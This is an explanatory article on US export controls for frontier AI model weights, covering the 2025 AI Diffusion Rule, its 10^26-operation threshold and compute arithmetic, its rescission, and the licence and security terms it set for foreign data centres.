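# Export control of frontier AI model weights: the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, its rescission, and what a revival could require of foreign hosts

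## What are model weights, and how does US export law reach them?

Export controls on AI model weights use trade law to restrict who may receive the files that make up an advanced AI model. The United States first adopted such a control in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on civilian and dual-use items, issued the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule dealt with computer chips, but it also created a control category, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of the most advanced models. Four months later, under a new administration, BIS announced that it was withdrawing the rule. It never enforced the rule, and it removed the category from the regulations in November 2026.

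The statute behind the category is still in force, so a later administration could issue a new version of the rule. The requirements it could place on foreign companies that store or run American models depend on how export law treats model weights, which are files of numbers.

### The file and the service

A neural network produces its answers by multiplying and adding an enormous quantity of numbers. Some come from the user's input. The rest, called weights, are values the model learned in training, and they stay the same from one user to the next. Harvard Law Review's June 2026 essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes them as numerical parameters that, combined with the model's architecture, are the entire working model. The architecture is the plan of how the parts connect. The weights make up nearly all of the model's size, and producing them accounts for nearly all the cost of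 training.

Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so the weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a single solid-state drive. Copying them over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 27 minutes. Rounding each weight to one byte, a form of quantization, halves the file size but somewhat reduces the model's quality.

According to *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Gibson Dunn, BIS thought in 2025 that evasion through foreign subsidiaries was an even greater risk for weights than for chips, because a copy of the weights can be sent anywhere in the world instantaneously. A 2-terabyte file does take some time to transfer, but a training cluster fills a building, and its parts have to cross borders as freight.

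Whoever has the file still needs chips to run it, though far fewer than the developer needed to create it. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 15 of them, which fit in two ordinary AI servers, are just enough to hold a 2-terabyte model. Serving millions of customers takes much more hardware, but a small group of users could run the model with very little.

Most people who use a frontier model never have access to its weights. They send a prompt, and the provider's servers run the model and send back an answer. The provider can log the exchange, filter it, refuse it or close the account. It has none of these controls over a copy of the weights on someone else's machine. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that nobody can recall weights after release and that fine-tuning, or further training, can get past the built-in safeguards. The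 paper is discussing open weights, which anyone may download, but both points also apply to closed weights once a copy has left the developer's control.

The distinction between using a model and possessing its weights is not always clear. In distillation, a user sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers, which copies some of the first model's abilities without access to its weights. The distinction also blurs when a foreign data centre runs an American model for local customers, who receive only a service even though the weights are stored abroad. A revived control would affect these hosts most directly.

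### When the regulations apply

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The first question, before any about licences, is whether an item falls within the regulations' jurisdiction, or is "subject to the EAR". BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out the regulations' scope, includes every item in the United States and every US-origin item anywhere in the world. A weights file that a company trained in Oregon therefore remains subject to the EAR when it is on a disk in Norway.

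The EAR also covers some foreign-made items, including products in which controlled American components or software make up more than a set share of the product's value. That share is 25 percent for most destinations and 10 percent for a few under the heaviest US restrictions. For certain sensitive items, any amount of controlled US content is enough.

The other ground is the foreign direct product rule. Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes an AI chip for a buyer in Malaysia. The chip has never been in the United States and may contain no American part. BIS still treats it as subject to the EAR if it is of a listed type and either the chip or the factory's essential equipment is the "direct product" of listed US technology or software, such as a controlled design program. The rule for advanced chips applies to any destination, so the Malaysian buyer needs US permission to send the chip on to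 China. Most advanced chips depend on some American software or technology, so few fall outside the rule. The 2025 rule extended this control from the chips to the weights that foreign developers trained on them.

BIS does not regard software or technology as subject to the EAR once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, and posting it on an open website is enough. (Encryption software and files for printing firearms have their own rules.) BIS can therefore control closed weights but not open ones, however powerful the model.

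### Classification, and the movements that count

Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a licence depends largely on how it is classified. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, on which each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 4E091, the 4 stands for computers, the E for technology, and the remaining digits identify the entry. The most advanced AI chips are classified as 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as EAR99. This class includes most ordinary commercial goods, which can go to most countries without a licence.

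The regulations then attach to particular movements of the item. For weights they would work roughly like this:

- A company copies the file from Virginia to a server in Dublin. This is an export.
- The Dublin server sends it on to Singapore. This is a reexport, from one foreign country to another.
- The Dublin company hands the file to a different Irish company, or puts it to a different use. This is an in-country transfer.
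- An engineer from India, working in California on a temporary visa, receives the file at the office. If weights are "technology", this is a deemed export to India, although nothing has left the building.

A deemed export requires a "release", in which a foreign person inspects the technology or source code or receives it in an exchange. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS said in 2016 that potential access is not a release. BIS has also long treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. On that reading, a customer who prompts a hosted model receives no export, because the weights never reach the customer. The Commerce Department took a different position in June 2026, in a letter that restricted foreign nationals' access to two hosted models.

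BIS also exempts some encrypted data. Sending or storing unclassified technology or software under end-to-end encryption does not count as an export if the cryptography meets the federal standard or works at least as well, no third party has the means of decryption, and nobody intentionally stores the data in Country Group D:5. That group covers destinations under a US arms embargo, including China. An American developer could therefore keep an encrypted backup of its weights in Frankfurt without exporting them, as long as the data centre had no key. Handing over the key, knowing that this would release the contents without a required authorisation, needs the same authorisation as handing over the contents. The exemption is much less useful to a host that runs the model, because its chips must at some point work on decrypted weights.

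### When a licence is necessary

A licence requirement can come from the Commerce Control List. Each ECCN on the list carries reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability, which determine the destinations for which an exporter needs a licence. Items under 4E091 required a licence for every destination.

A licence requirement can also come from the recipient or the use, whatever the item's classification. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties, and exports to them need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. Other provisions cover uses such as weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. BIS can also notify a single company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular item, use or recipient.

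The newest end-use control uses this method to regulate chips according to whom a data centre serves. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, sets out its terms. Since November 19, 2026, shipping advanced chips to any country has required a licence if the shipper knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip capacity. That is roughly 760 chips, based on a 2025 White House conversion that equated 26.9 million units with about 1,700 advanced chips. The control also applies when a data centre changes its customers after delivery, even if its present owner had no part in the original sale. BIS still regulates the chips and not the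 cloud service, but a foreign operator may need a US licence to take on a new client.

Items that require a licence can still be exported. The exporter first looks for a licence exception, a standing permission for transactions that meet stated conditions. If none fits, the exporter applies for a licence, and BIS reviews the application under a published policy. That policy may be a presumption of approval, under which BIS normally grants the licence, a presumption of denial, under which it normally refuses, or case-by-case review, which falls between the two. The choice of policy can matter more than the licence requirement, and BIS can change it quickly. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review but kept the licence requirement.

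### Where weights stood before 2025

Before January 2025 no ECCN named model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes that month's rule as the first export restriction on them. Even before that rule, an American developer's unpublished weights were subject to the EAR because they were of US origin, and they were EAR99 by default because no entry on the list covered them. The developer could send them to a data centre in Brazil or the United Arab Emirates without a licence, but needed one to send them to an embargoed country or a company on the Entity List, or for a prohibited use.

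Even this default assumed that weights count as "technology" or "software". The regulations define technology, broadly, as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and information outside that definition is not subject to the EAR. A list of a trillion numbers that no human can interpret does not fit that definition neatly. Harvard Law Review concludes only that access to weights is "probably" a release of technology, and cites the law professor Alan Rozenshtein for the view that the weights are the technology item itself.

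How weights are classified can affect whether sharing them with a foreign employee in the United States counts as an export. The definition of a deemed export covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, which machines execute. If weights are more like object code, a laboratory in San Francisco could give them to a foreign employee without exporting them. BIS classified the models within 4E091 as technology, which is what the E stands for. Now that the entry is gone, it is again unsettled whether weights are technology or something closer to object code.

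### How the idea of a control arose

The control on weights grew out of the control on chips. In October 2022 BIS restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, partly because of China's use of AI for military modernisation and surveillance. It updated the restrictions a year later. But a Chinese military laboratory that obtained a copy of a powerful model's weights could use the model without having the chips to train one.

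President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used computing power to identify which models were powerful enough to matter. It told companies to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computational operations, which would take about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips three months at 40 percent of their peak speed. Companies also had to report who owned and possessed the weights and how they protected them. The order did not limit exports, but it gave officials a threshold they could check before anyone had tested the model. CEPA, a Washington think tank, saw early signs that officials would base export controls on computing power too.

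Theft of weights became a separate policy subject in spring 2024. That May, Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues published *Securing AI Model Weights* at RAND, a research institute with long ties to the US military. They catalogued 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the hardware supply chain, and set out five security levels for increasingly capable attackers. They judged that the highest level, meant to withstand the most capable states, was years away and would need help from the national security agencies. The report was about how developers should defend themselves, but it also raised a problem for export policy, because a licence requirement restrains companies that obey the law and does little by itself to prevent theft.

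That same month, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was considering restricting exports of closed models, with the 10^26 threshold as one possible test. A bipartisan group in the House also introduced the ENFORCE Act, which would have amended ECRA to give BIS explicit power to control exports of AI systems. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, but Congress did not pass it. In September 2024 BIS proposed requiring developers above the threshold to report regularly. In January 2025, without a new statute, it went much further and imposed export controls on model weights through the AI Diffusion Rule.

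### Timeline, January 2025 to November 2026

- January 13, 2025: the 2025 rule takes effect. BIS (2025) publishes it in the Federal Register two days later, at volume 90, page 4544. Companies have until May 15 to comply with most of it.
- January 20, 2025: President Trump, on his first day in office, revokes the 2023 executive order on AI. The 2025 rule stays on the books.
- May 13, 2025: two days before the compliance date, BIS announces that it will rescind the rule and tells its officers not to enforce it.
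- February 26, 2026: BIS sends the White House a final rule that would rescind parts of the 2025 rule. It withdraws the draft on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a blog that follows federal rulemaking. In early April the official text of the EAR still contains the provisions on weights.
- June 12, 2026: the Commerce Department informs Anthropic by letter that it needs a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic cannot check every user's nationality in real time, as Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains, so it disables both models for all customers. The requirement lasts 18 days.
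- November 16, 2026: BIS files BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) for public inspection. This rule contains the new control on data centres and formally rescinds the 2025 rule.
- November 19, 2026: the new rule takes effect, and ECCN 4E091 disappears from the Commerce Control List.

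## Which models did the 2025 rule control?

*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the full text of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, sets out ECCN 4E091 in a single line: "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations.'" Much longer notes beneath the entry define "parameters" and "operations" and exempt several kinds of model. BIS deleted the entry in November 2026, but anyone drafting a new one would probably start from it.

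A developer could have applied the test in this order:

1. If the weights are published, the entry does not cover them.
2. If the developer started from a published model and added only a limited amount of training, the entry does not cover the result.
3. For any other model, count the operations that went into training. Below 10^26, the entry does not cover it.
4. At or above 10^26, compare the count with what it would take to match the best published model. If the count is lower, the entry does not cover the model.
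5. Any model still left falls under 4E091, and exporting its weights anywhere requires a licence or a licence exception.

### What counts as a parameter

A parameter is any value the model learns during training, and the technical notes treat "parameters" and "model weights" as the same thing. The entry did not cover the architecture or the training code. BIS reasoned that these are often public or easier to reverse-engineer than the weights are to reproduce, and that a model without trained weights produces only meaningless output. The rule also added no restrictions on using a model through an app or a programming interface.

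The entry has no minimum quantity, so read literally, it covers a single layer of a controlled model as well as the whole file. It does not cover every checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training), because a checkpoint saved after 9 × 10^25 operations is under the threshold even if the finished model is over it.

### Counting the operations

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication or an addition. The count includes both pre-training, the first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and any later training, such as fine-tuning. It excludes collecting and curating the training data.

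The technical notes explain the arithmetic with a one-layer model in which each of I inputs connects to each of O outputs. Each connection has its own weight, so the number of parameters is N = I × O. To process one piece of data, the computer multiplies each weight by its input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter, or 2N. It then works backwards from the error in the output, using 2N operations to trace the error back to the inputs and another 2N to calculate a correction for each weight. One piece of data therefore takes 6N operations, and D pieces take 6ND.

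For a language model, D is the number of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens comes to

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations,

which is 4 percent short of the threshold. With 45 trillion tokens the result is 1.08 × 10^26, and the entry covers the model. The crossing point is about 41.7 trillion tokens.

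A developer this close to the threshold could not rely on 6ND alone, because the notes require a count of every step in training and the formula leaves some out. It mainly omits attention, in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. Suppose the layers are 16,384 numbers wide, as in Meta's similarly sized Llama 3.1 405B, and the model trains on passages of 8,192 tokens. Attention then adds 4 to 8 percent to the 6ND count, depending on whether one includes comparisons that efficient software skips, which brings the 40-trillion-token model to the threshold or just past it.

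### Reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models

Developers now usually add reinforcement learning after pre-training. The model attempts many problems, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that scored well. Generating an attempt takes about 2N operations per token, and training on it takes another 6N.

Suppose the developer of the 9.6 × 10^25 model adds reinforcement learning on 1.5 trillion tokens. The training takes 3.6 × 10^24 operations, which brings the total to 9.96 × 10^25, just under the 10^26 threshold. Generating the attempts that the model trains on takes another 1.2 × 10^24. If those operations also count, the total is 1.008 × 10^26, just over the threshold. The notes can be read either way, because they count steps in the training process but exclude the collection of training data, and generating attempts is both.

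A mixture-of-experts model raises a different problem because it uses only some of its parameters at a time. Much of its network consists of blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The notes do not mention this design, but they define operations as the arithmetic that training requires, so N most naturally means the active parameters, those that process a given token.

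Counting all of a model's parameters, instead of only those active for each token, can greatly overstate its training compute. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Counting all the parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25, eighteen times as many.

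| Model | Operations by 6ND | 10^26 or more? |
|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters, 40 trillion tokens | 9.6 × 10^25 | No |
| 400 billion parameters, 45 trillion tokens | 1.08 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 400 billion parameters, 40 trillion tokens, plus reinforcement learning on 1.5 trillion (training only) | 9.96 × 10^25 | No |
| The same, including generation of the attempts | 1.008 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Mixture of experts, 2 trillion parameters with 100 billion active, 40 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10^25 | No |

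### Training on another model's output

Without the third technical note, a laboratory could have avoided the control by distilling its largest model into a small one and exporting that. Under the note, if more than 10 percent of a model's training operations use unpublished data from a single other model, the developer must add the operations that generated the data to the model's total. If the other model's weights are also unpublished, the developer must add all the operations used to train that model too.

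A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens has a count of 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If 15 percent of those tokens came from its developer's closed flagship model, which took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, the smaller model's count rises to more than 2.1 × 10^26. If only 9 percent did, the count stays at 1.2 × 10^25.

Different checkpoints and fine-tuned versions of the generating model counted as one model. If several closed models supplied the data, the developer added only the training operations of the largest to its total, and no operation counted twice. A company that trained on a competitor's output would have found the total harder to calculate, because it needed a training figure that the competitor had probably never disclosed.

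### Published weights, and models built on them

The exemption for published weights uses the EAR's ordinary definition of "published", in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. The definition requires that an item be available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting the item on an open website qualifies, as does placing it in a public library or selling it by subscription to anyone who wants it.

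Many models described as open do not clearly meet this definition. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, notes that open-weight models often carry contractual terms on commercial use and redistribution. Terms that let anyone download the weights but forbid passing them on restrict further dissemination. On a strict reading, a model released under such terms would still need an export licence if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS seems not to have intended this, since its explanation of the rule uses "open-weight" and "published" interchangeably.

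BIS exempted open models for practical reasons. In January 2025 it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also thought that open weights helped small companies, safety researchers and governments that wanted to examine the risks for themselves, and that for now these benefits outweighed the dangers. BIS took this view even though NTIA, another Commerce Department agency, had acknowledged in a 2024 report that BIS cites that release is irreversible. Under the exemption, a company might need a licence to send its weights to one data centre in Brazil but could publish the same file online without one.

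A developer could further train a published model without the result becoming controlled, as long as the added training used no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the floor set in Note 2, whichever was higher. (The rule's introduction gave the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the entry itself said 2.5 × 10^25, and the text of a regulation prevails over its introduction.) Since 25 percent of 10^26 is 2.5 × 10^25, the percentage would matter only if the floor rose above 10^26. The allowance was enough to train a conventional model with 400 billion parameters on more than 10 trillion additional tokens.

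Exceeding the allowance did not by itself make a model controlled. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A company that added 3 × 10^25 would have exceeded the allowance, but the total of 6.8 × 10^25 would still have been below the threshold. A separate 25 percent limit applied to fine-tuning models that were already controlled. It was among the conditions for authorised data centres, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces.

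### The moving floor

Note 2 was meant to exclude models that were no longer worth stealing. BIS argued that nobody has a reason to divert the weights of a closed model when a better open one is available to everybody.

The floor is the number of operations it would take to train a model as capable as the most capable published model, using the most efficient published methods. Capability is judged by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". The entry does not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than the floor. If the floor were 3 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would need no licence, even though that is twice the nominal threshold. Under the note, the number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", so the floor can only rise.

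BIS said it would exempt closed models less powerful than the best open one, but the note compares the operations used to train models, not their power. If a very efficient open model took 2 × 10^25 operations and performed as well as a closed model that took 3 × 10^26, the closed model would remain under control because it used fifteen times as many operations as the open one.

A broader reading of the note would avoid this, but the narrower one seems more natural. If the number must not fall as algorithms improve, it could perhaps be the amount of computation needed to match the open model with the methods of January 2025, when the rule took effect, which would put the floor much higher. But the note names no base date. On the narrower reading, later discoveries do not lower the number once a published model has set it.

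### Who decided

A developer whose count was below 10^26 could classify the model itself. A developer that relied on the floor could do so only by using published BIS guidance or a published technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. Otherwise, it could ask BIS for a classification.

BIS's *Part 748* sets out the procedure for requesting a classification. The developer files electronically, proposes a classification with reasons, and attaches technical specifications detailed enough for BIS to check the proposal. One request can normally cover up to six items. The 2025 rule added § 748.3(f) for developers who wanted BIS to confirm that a model was under the floor. That paragraph refers to an "average" of benchmarks where the entry has "aggregate", and neither provision names the benchmarks or explains how to weight them. BIS's answer would have settled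 the classification but not whether the weights were subject to the EAR at all.

### Applying the test in late 2026

Developers of closed models often disclose too little for outsiders to calculate how many operations they used in training. When Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI models, compiled a list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, it searched for models that scored at least as well as the lowest-scoring model known to have passed that threshold. It then had to estimate the operations for several of them indirectly.

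Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten notable models above the higher threshold of 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg charts Epoch's database up to August 2026 and finds that the largest training runs are still growing exponentially, though the estimates for recent models are uncertain.

BIS wrote in January 2025 that leading developers were increasing the size of their training runs by several multiples a year. If the largest closed model was right at the threshold then, and the largest runs have since tripled each year, the largest closed model in November 2026 would have taken roughly 7.5 × 10^26 operations to train. On that basis, the entry would cover the leading American laboratories' flagship models, very probably including the two Anthropic models that the Commerce Department restricted by letter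 in June 2026. It would also cover many of the laboratories' smaller models, if they trained these on enough of a flagship's output.

The number of these models that the floor would release depends on how one reads Note 2. On the narrow reading, the floor may release none. Many recent open models use the mixture-of-experts design, which keeps their training operation counts low. A model with 50 billion active parameters would have to train on more than 330 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, and a floor below 10^26 has no effect.

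On the broad reading, the floor rises with the frontier but lags behind it. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. They add that the evidence since then has been mixed, with DeepSeek closing the gap and Meta's Llama 4 falling short of expectations. With training compute tripling each year, a 22-month lag puts the floor at about 1 × 10^26 operations and a 5-month lag puts it at about 4.7 × 10^26. With a 5-month lag, only the newest closed models would need a licence.

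The lag may now be shorter still. In the summer of 2026 ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, reported that a Chinese model had matched the top American systems. If a model like that is open, the rule would control almost nothing under the broad reading, but under the narrow reading it could still control every American flagship model, even though an equally good one is free to download.

Distillation complicates this further. In the same week, according to ComplexDiscovery, the White House accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of distillation. If the best open model were trained largely on the answers of a closed American one, the rule on synthetic data would arguably add the American model's training compute to the open model's count. That could raise the floor well above 10^26 even on the narrow reading, so distillation could help free American models from control. A new version of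 the note would at least need a base date and a named set of benchmarks. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 revision of the index that allows direct comparisons between models.

### Is computing power the right measure?

The main advantage of counting operations is that a developer sets its computing budget before training begins, so it can tell months ahead whether it will need a licence. Nobody has to test the model or agree on how dangerous it is. That suits export law, in which companies mostly classify their own goods and face penalties for mistakes. ECRA calls for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely".

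BIS set the threshold at 10^26 partly because controlling models below that level would have achieved little. Those models were already on computers around the world, and foreign developers offered their own. Government experts also expected the next generation, at 10^26 and above, to make activities that threaten national security significantly easier.

But BIS claimed a general consensus on the link between computing power and performance only for "a fixed model architecture", and architectures keep changing. Improvements in design and training let developers reach the same level of ability with fewer operations, so models as capable as those BIS worried about in 2025 will eventually fall below the threshold. A model can also perform better by working longer on each question, which doesn't increase the number of operations used to train it.

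The rule also left a gap for small specialised models, even though one of BIS's examples of a dangerous system was a model trained on chemical or biological data that could help non-experts make weapons. Training a model with 40 billion parameters on 9 trillion units of genetic data would take about 2 × 10^24 operations, or 2 percent of the threshold.

A foreign host cannot work out the count from the model file. The file's size shows roughly how many parameters the model has, but not how many tokens the developer trained it on. A Brazilian company that received the 400-billion-parameter model at its data centre could not tell whether the developer had used 40 trillion tokens, which left the weights uncontrolled, or 45 trillion, which made them subject to a licence. It would have to rely on what the developer told it, and a host with a stolen copy might have no way to ask the developer.

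The usual alternative to a compute threshold is a capability threshold. The regulator would list particular abilities, such as guiding a non-expert through making a chemical weapon or carrying out a cyberattack unaided, and control any model that showed them in tests. This would cover dangerous small models and exempt harmless large ones. But nobody can run the final tests until the weights exist, and by then the developer may already have copied them to data centres abroad. The results also depend on how hard the testers try and what tools they give the model, and later fine-tuning can bring out abilities that the tests missed. Exporters would have much less certainty about which models are controlled than they would under a compute threshold.

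The European Union combines the two approaches. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure (European Commission, 2025). The Commission can also designate models as posing systemic risk. A mistaken classification does less harm in the EU because it gives the developer extra duties rather than banning export of the weights.

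A revived 4E091 could borrow this structure, and BIS said in 2025 that it would consider better measures as they became available. Developers would have to submit a model for testing based on its count of operations, and the test results would determine whether its weights needed a licence. This would delay some exports, and small specialised models would still escape control unless BIS could also name individual models, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's in June 2026.

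## On what terms could a foreign data centre hold controlled weights?

Under the 2025 rule, sending weights covered by 4E091 to a foreign data centre required a BIS licence or a licence exception. The only exception that covered weights depended mainly on where the host's parent company was headquartered. A host that qualified had to meet strict security standards but did not have to apply to BIS. Any other host needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse.

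BIS never enforced these terms, so they are untested in practice. Some are ambiguous, and in several places BIS's explanation contradicts the regulation, which takes precedence.

### The licence requirement and its exemption for staff

Section 742.6(a)(13) of the EAR, which AGORA reproduces, required a licence for every export, reexport or in-country transfer of a 4E091 item, whatever the destination. BIS included even close allies because it saw some risk of theft wherever the weights went, and a universal requirement let it attach conditions to every transfer.

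The same paragraph exempted some employees. BIS listed 19 destinations where it thought the risk of diversion was low: the United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company headquartered in one of these destinations, or whose ultimate parent was, could share the weights with its "permanent regular employees" of any nationality without a deemed-export licence. The exemption also covered deemed reexports, in which a company abroad releases technology to an employee from a third country.

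The EAR's definition of these employees covers people whose jobs last at least a year, and contractors who work full-time and long-term under the company's direction. An Indian or Chinese engineer on the permanent staff of a San Francisco laboratory could therefore have received the weights without a licence, but a summer intern from either country would have needed one. BIS's explanation refers more loosely to anyone such a company employs, which would have exempted the intern too.

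### How BIS would have judged an application

BIS's introduction to the rule describes its review policy for weights in two different ways, one page apart. In the first, BIS presumes denial for every application, because a terrorist group that obtained a single copy could keep the model's full abilities permanently. In the second, BIS presumes approval for listed countries and denial for all others. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), a law-firm summary, repeats only the first.

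Neither account matches the regulation. Section 742.6(b)(14) sets a presumption of denial for end users that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, outside the listed countries, wherever the data centre is. An Emirati company would therefore face a presumption of denial even for a data centre in Paris. The paragraph sets no presumption for end users from the listed countries. For them, BIS would probably have followed its introduction to the rule and leaned towards approval, though few of these companies would have needed to apply.

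An applicant could try to overcome the presumption. BIS wrote that it would consider the sensitivity of the destination, the performance of the model and the security measures the recipient agreed to. But it published no standard that would have guaranteed success.

### License Exception AIA

The exception for weights, *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, was still in the official regulations on eCFR in August 2026. Under § 740.27(a)(3), an exporter could send weights to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country, as long as the company received them outside Macau and Country Group D:5. The storage site also had to comply with the security rules in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of Supplement No. 10 to part 748.

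AIA's headquarters condition applied to the recipient, and the exporter's own nationality did not matter. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes the condition correctly. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, wrongly describes AIA as an exception for exports by companies from the United States and its partners. Under that reading, an American laboratory could have sent its weights to an Emirati host without a licence.

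The wording of AIA leaves it unclear whether a company such as a French subsidiary of an Emirati group qualifies. Its headquarters are in a listed country, which is enough on a literal reading. But BIS wrote in its introduction that nobody could use AIA for a company whose ultimate parent was outside the listed countries, and a licence application for the same company would face a presumption of denial under § 742.6(b)(14). BIS evidently meant eligibility to depend on the parent's location, so a cautious exporter would have applied for a licence.

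AIA required less paperwork for weights than for chips. A chip exporter had to obtain a signed certificate from the recipient and, for large orders, send it to BIS. Exporters of weights had neither duty. They had to keep records that BIS could inspect, but BIS would not automatically have learned which foreign sites held controlled models.

It is also unclear whether the exporter had to tell the host that the file was a 4E091 item. BIS's introduction to the rule includes weights among the items whose classification the exporter must give the recipient, but the regulation puts that requirement under a heading that covers only chips and related software and technology. Without notice, a host could not have worked out the classification from the file.

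The security conditions were due to start later than the rest. GAO, the audit office of Congress, gives a compliance date of January 15, 2026, for some provisions. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) identifies these as paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, and adds that companies could use some of the rule's licence exceptions immediately. So for its first year, AIA would apparently have required only the right ownership and location.

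### Security at the storage site

BIS wrote Supplement No. 10 for "validated end users", data-centre companies that it would approve in advance to receive large numbers of advanced chips. Companies from listed countries could seek universal status, which covered sites in most of the world. Others could seek national status one country at a time. Under AIA, three of the supplement's 19 paragraphs applied to every site that stored controlled weights, whether or not the host was a validated end user.

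| Paragraph of Supplement No. 10 | Every AIA storage site | Validated end users |
|---|---|---|
| 7: training and fine-tuning | No | Yes |
| 8: where weights may be stored | No (AIA has its own conditions) | Yes |
| 11: monitoring, records and audits | No | Yes |
| 14: baseline security | Yes | Yes |
| 15: AI-specific cybersecurity | Yes | Yes |
| 18: staff vetting | Yes | Yes |

Paragraph 14 was probably the most expensive to meet. It required security consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's programme for approving cloud services for its own agencies. That level has about 410 controls, on matters ranging from passwords to fire protection. BIS added nine more from the same federal catalogue, including tests in which people try to break into the building, a permanent security operations centre and round-the-clock guards.

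The site also had to follow parts of the Defense Department's construction standard for rooms that hold intelligence material. The server area could have no windows, and the site needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. An outside assessor had to attest to compliance with the federal controls every year, and the host had to make the attestation available to BIS. The assessor had to be recognised by FedRAMP and to have already certified a cloud provider at the High level.

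Under paragraph 18, the host needed a plan for vetting everyone with access to the building or its systems, and a programme for detecting insider threats. It had to deny unescorted access to people on US sanctions lists and to anyone who had worked for a government, military or intelligence service in Macau or Country Group D:5, or for a party on the Entity List. Former employees of private companies from those destinations needed extra vetting.

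BIS based the test on employment history rather than nationality, which avoids a blanket ban on Chinese citizens, for example. But the exclusion is very broad. Lebanon is in Country Group D:5, so paragraph 18, read literally, would bar a technician in Marseille from working unescorted if she had once taught at a Lebanese state school.

### The six-month extraction test

Under paragraph 15, the host had to follow the National Security Agency's 2024 guidance on deploying AI systems and keep logs of how people used the model. It also had to store the weights on devices that no other organisation used and that held no other organisation's data. Read literally, this could stop a server that holds the weights from processing customers' prompts. But paragraph 7 allows customers to use hosted models, so BIS more likely wanted to keep weights off the shared disks of an ordinary public cloud.

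The most original part of the paragraph limits how fast data can leave. The host had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, work out the output rate each one needed for its proper job, and cap it at that rate. If the weights could still leak out within six months at the capped rate, the host could give access only through a narrow, well-defined application programming interface (API), which accepts a fixed set of requests, such as a prompt to answer. The host also had to secure the API against model extraction attacks, which would presumably include large-scale distillation.

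Six months is about 15.8 million seconds. For a model whose weights take up 2 terabytes, the critical rate is

(2 × 10^12 bytes) ÷ (1.58 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 127,000 bytes per second,

or about 1 megabit a second. The 10-gigabit connection that can copy the same file in 27 minutes is ten thousand times faster.

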